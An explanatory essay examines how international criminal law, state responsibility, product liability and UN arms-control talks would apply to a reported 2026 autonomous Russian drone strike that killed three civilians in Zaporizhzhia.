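On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, apparently with nobody steering it. The attack is a useful test of how far existing law reaches. A court would not accept the excuse that the machine was to blame, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that a particular person committed a particular crime, and a bereaved family would need a defendant whom a court can order to pay.

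### The attack in Zaporizhzhia

The dead were a 19-year-old university student and two men aged 41 and 48. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, the drone was flying in a group of about six, none transmitting radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. Each carried a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine its code and the terrain images it used to stay on course.

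They believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place, such as a gas station, where it picks a target, such as a propane tank. This drone did not reach a tank; Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that it failed to clear a building and exploded near civilians taking shelter.

Most of this evidence comes from one side in the war. The Times's reporters photographed the computers in two of the drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed. The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering. The evidence for how the drone chose its targets is weaker, because it depends on the Ukrainian experts' reading of the code. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. A Ukrainian test near Bakhmut two years earlier had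 killed at least two soldiers.

Nobody has reported that the Russian drone had a decision filter. A filter might not have saved anyone, because the controller apparently never selected the people who died as targets. A filter that also controlled the fuze might have helped by keeping the warhead unarmed until the filter approved a target.

Even whether the drone was autonomous is arguable. It was if it would have attacked any propane tank it came across. But if the operator had picked out the tanks at this gas station, the drone would fall outside the American definition, and Russia could say that it was only a guided missile.

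### Intent and knowledge

The International Criminal Court can try Russians for war crimes committed in Ukraine, although Russia is not a member and is unlikely to hand anyone over. Under the court's statute, most crimes require both intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, the accused must have meant to cause it or known that it would happen "in the ordinary course of events".

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths, since the operators selected a category of target and not a victim. Probably nobody intended them, but intentionally attacking a civilian object is also a war crime, and a gas station is normally a civilian object. A prosecutor could charge whoever sent the drone with attacking the gas station, without showing that they wanted anyone to die. The drone's autonomy would make little difference to this charge, because a person chose the gas station.

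The defense would probably reply that the station supplied the Ukrainian army, which could make it a lawful target. The prosecutor might then allege another crime, launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. The word "clearly" makes this crime narrower than the ordinary ban on disproportionate attacks. Autonomy helps the accused, because someone who could not see the gas station when the drone arrived can plausibly say they did not know who was there.

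The officer might still have known that the drone was dangerous. Judges at the International Criminal Court have held that awareness of a risk is not enough to convict. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, however, accepted recklessness as enough in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. Ukraine's criminal code also treats a consequence as intended if the accused foresaw it and knowingly let it happen, so a Ukrainian court might convict an officer whom the International Criminal Court would acquit.

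The number of drones matters too. Suppose, with invented figures, that each drone has a 5% chance of crashing among civilians and killing someone, independently of the others. An officer who launches one can honestly say that it will probably kill no civilians. But Russia sent its drones in waves, and the chance that at least one of 60 drones will kill a civilian is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

An officer who knows these figures knows that the campaign will almost certainly kill civilians, but it is doubtful that this knowledge is enough for a conviction. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that international criminal law ties intent to a specific attack, and the risk in each attack is only 5%. On this reading, the law is more lenient toward an officer who almost certainly kills a civilian over 60 launches than toward one who does so with a single bomb, which is hard to defend.

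Now suppose that the drone had carried a filter like Arkin's, and that investigators recovered it.

| What investigators find | How it could count against the accused | How it could count for them |
|---|---|---|
| An order to attack propane tanks | A person chose a type of object that is usually civilian | Nobody chose people as targets |
| A rule against attacks near people, switched off | Someone knew of the danger and removed the protection | The rule may have been faulty and blocked lawful attacks |
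| Tolerated damage set to "high" | The officer expected, or at least accepted, civilian deaths | The officer may honestly have thought the target vital |
| A forecast of no civilian harm, made before launch | The officer may have known that such forecasts were unreliable | The officer had a reason to think that nobody would be hurt |

The settings are more useful than the log for proving a guilty mind. If a drone with no radio link detects and records a crowd, its operators cannot learn of the crowd from that record until someone recovers the drone. The log would contain what the software calculated, but a criminal court needs evidence of what a person knew at launch.

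The settings are also more likely to survive than the log. A drone that explodes may destroy its log, but some of the Russian drones failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. If they had all carried the same filter, investigators could have read its rules from an intact drone, even though they could never reconstruct the fatal flight.

### The commander's duty to prevent crimes

Command responsibility is a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. At the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be guilty even without knowing about the crimes, if the commander should have known under the circumstances. This standard is much lower than intent, so command responsibility seems promising for dealing with autonomous weapons that behave unexpectedly.

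A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent a subordinate's crime only if the subordinate committed one. A drone cannot commit a crime because it has no intent, so its commander cannot be guilty on this basis. Treating the drone as a soldier under the commander's control would not change this.

Command responsibility can apply when a person uses a drone to commit a crime. If an operator aimed a drone at a gas station knowing it was purely civilian, the operator committed a crime, and a commander who should have known and did nothing may be guilty too. If the commander ordered the attack, the prosecutor can charge the commander directly. The doctrine fails to apply only when no one involved had the intent required for a crime, which is the case that worries people most.

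A filter could weaken a commander's defense by notifying the commander of overrides. Ukraine said that Russia had been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. If operators had been switching off a rule that protected civilian buildings, and the software had reported this to headquarters before each launch, the commander could hardly claim ignorance in July. Arkin's design sends such a report to higher authorities whenever two people override a block.

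A filter could also help a commander's defense, because commanders must take "all necessary and reasonable measures" to prevent crimes. Fitting a filter that an operator cannot switch off alone is one such sensible measure, but it would be a poor defense for a commander who then did not read its warnings.

### What Russia would owe

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they disobey orders. This rule applies to the Russian soldiers who program and launch a drone, so nobody has to decide whether the drone itself acts for Russia. A court can usually hold the state responsible without finding any individual guilty.

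Holding Russia responsible for the drone attack in Zaporizhzhia requires finding that it broke a rule. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, to which Russia is a party, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their target is military. They must also cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. Nobody could have called off the drone in Zaporizhzhia, because it had no antenna. When an army can't communicate with a weapon after launch, the attack can be cancelled only if the weapon is able to do it.

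This is where a filter could help a state most. A filter that recognized people at a gas station and aborted the attack would itself be a precaution, and its settings would be evidence that the army had tried to obey the law. But leaving the filter out would also become harder to justify. If Russia had a working filter and removed it to make the drones cheaper, Ukraine could argue that Russia had chosen not to take a feasible precaution.

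Ukraine might have trouble getting the records, since Russia would hold any that could not be recovered from wreckage. An international court can sometimes draw conclusions without such records. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the waters in which mines had damaged two British warships. A court might similarly draw conclusions about a state that refused to produce its filter's settings.

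Finding a court is harder, because the International Court of Justice needs a state's consent and Russia has been outside the European Convention on Human Rights since September 2022. The families can file a claim with the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023, though registering a claim does not guarantee payment. The register covers harm from Russia's unlawful acts in Ukraine, including the invasion itself, so the families should not have to prove anything about the drone's software.

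### Suing the army or the manufacturer

A family might instead sue in an ordinary court. States are usually immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts. Ukraine's Supreme Court decided in 2022 that Russia could not rely on immunity in cases about harm from the war, but a Ukrainian judgment is hard to collect from Russia.

Nvidia, which made the computer, is another possible defendant, but a chip that runs the program its owner loads is not defective. Semafor also reports that the model is not sold in Russia but can be bought through resale markets, so Nvidia may never have dealt with the drone's builders. Whoever wrote the targeting software would be a more natural defendant, if the family could identify them and bring them before a court.

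Under American law, a military manufacturer that can be sued may still avoid liability for a defective design. In 1988 the US Supreme Court considered a lawsuit over the death of David Boyle, a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward and water pressure held it shut. The court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about any dangers that only the contractor knew of.

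For a filter, the outcome of this test depends on the paperwork. The contractor has a good defense if the army specified that the search should stop at the first acceptable weapon and the software does that, but a much weaker one if the contractor chose that shortcut and never mentioned it. Logs could show that the software met its specification, which might clear the manufacturer. The family would then have nobody to sue, because American law also protects the government from claims over combat in wartime.

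Legislators can make lawsuits against manufacturers easier to win. The European Union's 2024 directive on product liability treats software as a product, lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and lets judges presume a defect when technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove one. A similar rule for weapons would give manufacturers a reason to keep good logs, since a company without them could lose the case.

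### Is there a gap in the law?

In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued that these routes would usually fail for fully autonomous weapons. A robot cannot have criminal intent. A commander or programmer would be guilty if they meant the robot to commit a crime, but usually not if it acted unpredictably. Command responsibility would not apply because the robot could not commit the underlying crime. Immunity and the cost of proving a defect would block most lawsuits. No-fault compensation could help victims but would not hold anyone accountable. The two groups concluded that countries should ban the weapons before armies acquired them.

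In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), the legal scholar Michael Schmitt defended existing law, arguing that a person does not escape responsibility merely because no human controls a particular engagement. People still have to program the weapon and decide to use it. A person who programs it to commit war crimes is guilty of them, and so is a commander who sends it where they know it cannot tell soldiers from civilians.

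Schmitt is right about the gas station if it was civilian. People chose it as the target, and if they knew it was civilian, an ordinary war crimes charge fits. Critics who start from the machine's final decision can make such a case look more mysterious than it is. But all of Schmitt's examples involve someone with a guilty mind. They do not settle what should happen if the station was a lawful target, the officers had reason to think it was empty, and the drone crashed among people nobody expected to be there.

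Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects to this position because nobody can verify what a drone saw or attacked in a jammed area, even afterwards. This is a serious problem of proof, but it does not show that the officers were innocent. It may be easier to establish what they knew before the launch than what the drone saw.

Neha Jain, a scholar of international criminal law, takes a middle position in a 2016 chapter on autonomous weapons and individual responsibility. Jain accepts that current doctrines fit these weapons badly and considers how criminal law might adapt, for example by punishing people who recklessly or negligently deploy a weapon they cannot predict. This would address the case of the officer with 60 drones, because a prosecutor would have to prove only that the officer took an unjustified risk. It would also make a filter's test results important evidence, because an officer who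 had read that one drone in 20 was likely to kill a civilian could not say that the danger was unforeseeable.

A more drastic solution is to impute the weapon's acts to its commander, so that the law treats an unlawful attack by the weapon as the commander's own. Employers already pay for many of the harms their employees cause at work, and a state could sensibly do the same for its weapons. Sending a careful officer to prison is different, because the officer would be liable but not blameworthy. The same is true of someone who agrees in advance to answer for whatever the weapon does, so neither approach would close the responsibility gap that philosophers describe.

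Jain's approach therefore seems better for criminal law, and imputation better for compensation. Together they would cover most of the cases in *Mind the Gap*. The remaining cases involve harm that no careful person could have foreseen, and it is probably right that nobody goes to prison for them.

### Checks before a weapon is used

These routes all apply after someone has died, but the law also requires a check beforehand. Under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state reviews its own weapon and does not have to publish the result. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

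A filter complicates this review because it is easy to change. Lawyers may approve a drone whose filter forbids attacks near hospitals, and an engineer may later delete that rule in a few minutes without touching the drone. Unless someone reviews the weapon again, its approval will rest on a rule the filter no longer contains.

What counts as part of the weapon can also be unclear. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons adopted a report on September 4, 2026 that describes such a system as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The system must also be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that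 the new wording may be much broader. The old wording would have excluded a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery, because the station is not necessary to fire a missile. Under the new wording, sensors and software that might contribute to an attack could count, and states might have to review them under Article 36.

The broader wording is an improvement for filters. A drone can drop a bomb without a filter, so under the narrower wording a manufacturer might have argued that the filter was an optional extra. Denying that the drone and the filter operate together is much harder.

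The 2023 version of the American directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires more than a legal review. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement in urgent cases. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised defenses that intercept incoming missiles. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The military must test each weapon under realistic conditions, and the weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input.

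A drone without an antenna cannot contact an operator, so under this directive the one in Zaporizhzhia would have had to stop by itself. A filter could make it do that, but the directive does not require one. It also does not ban autonomous weapons or specify how much human judgment is "appropriate". The directive is internal policy that the Pentagon can change, and a foreign victim cannot sue under it.

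### What the UN experts wrote about responsibility

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Under the group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text*, states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about autonomous weapons because "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Under this wording, a filter could not make the weapon accountable.

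Under the draft, states also "must" ensure that individuals are accountable and "must" have effective ways to investigate incidents that may have broken the law. They "should" provide training and interfaces that operators can understand. They should also limit the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and make sure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention. A filter could help enforce several of these limits, but it could not satisfy the draft's measure that a human should assess the legal obligations.

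Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the sentence about machines and added that accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapons. This claim is slightly overstated, since a commander who deliberately launched an uncontrollable weapon would be easy to hold accountable. The claim is true of an operator who could not influence the attack.

The draft changed before the group adopted its report. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. In it, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, lists "measures related to responsibility and accountability" among the agreed elements. Austria's delegate complains that a few delegations got important paragraphs deleted and made some fundamental changes at the last minute. The December wording is therefore good evidence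 of what states were discussing, but not of what they all accepted. Castellanos-Jankiewicz criticizes the adopted report for assigning no responsibility to the technology companies that build the weapons.

Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the group's progress but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, had said the same of the draft in August.

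### The Red Cross proposal

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC calls for two rules that go beyond existing law. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people set off by coming near them. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also worries that police forces, criminals and terrorists would acquire them.

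The second would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects can become lawful targets because of how an army uses them, but that use can change quickly. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes.

A gas station is not military by nature, even if army trucks fill up there, so the ICRC's rule would have prohibited the attack in Zaporizhzhia regardless of who bought the fuel. A prosecutor would need to know only that somebody had sent an autonomous weapon to attack the station, not whether it was a lawful target that day. A filter could apply this rule more reliably than most others, because it would check targets against a list of military equipment, which would not include propane tanks. It would not have to judge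 how people are using a building.

The rule against targeting people has a more serious drawback. If a filter someday made a drone better than soldiers at sparing civilians, as Arkin hopes, the rule would still forbid armies to use it against enemy troops. The ICRC would presumably answer that weapons spread and that other people modify them. This is a strong answer because a filter is software that whoever captures or buys the drone can remove.

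### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The convention's 128 parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the experts' work. They decide by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites Stop Killer Robots as saying that 98 states supported a legally binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons, and had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for more restrictions.

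Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text became weaker during the last night. At about two in the morning on Saturday, November 21, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, both were gone, and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

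The expert group will do this work in 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that the states postponed deciding between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework until the drafting is finished. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that states agreed to keep talking until 2028 after Russia blocked formal negotiations.

The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward". That description has some merit, because the group previously had to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025) and now has to draft the instrument itself. The ICRC said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. But the lack of that mandate may matter less than the consensus requirement, because Russia or the United States could still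 have blocked the treaty at the end even if the states had agreed to "negotiate".

Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere, as some did with anti-personnel landmines. When talks under the same convention failed to produce a complete ban, a group of countries negotiated one separately and signed it in 1997. Most of the world joined, but Russia did not, and it has since mined large areas of Ukraine. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty because they fear a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia could come under the same pressure.
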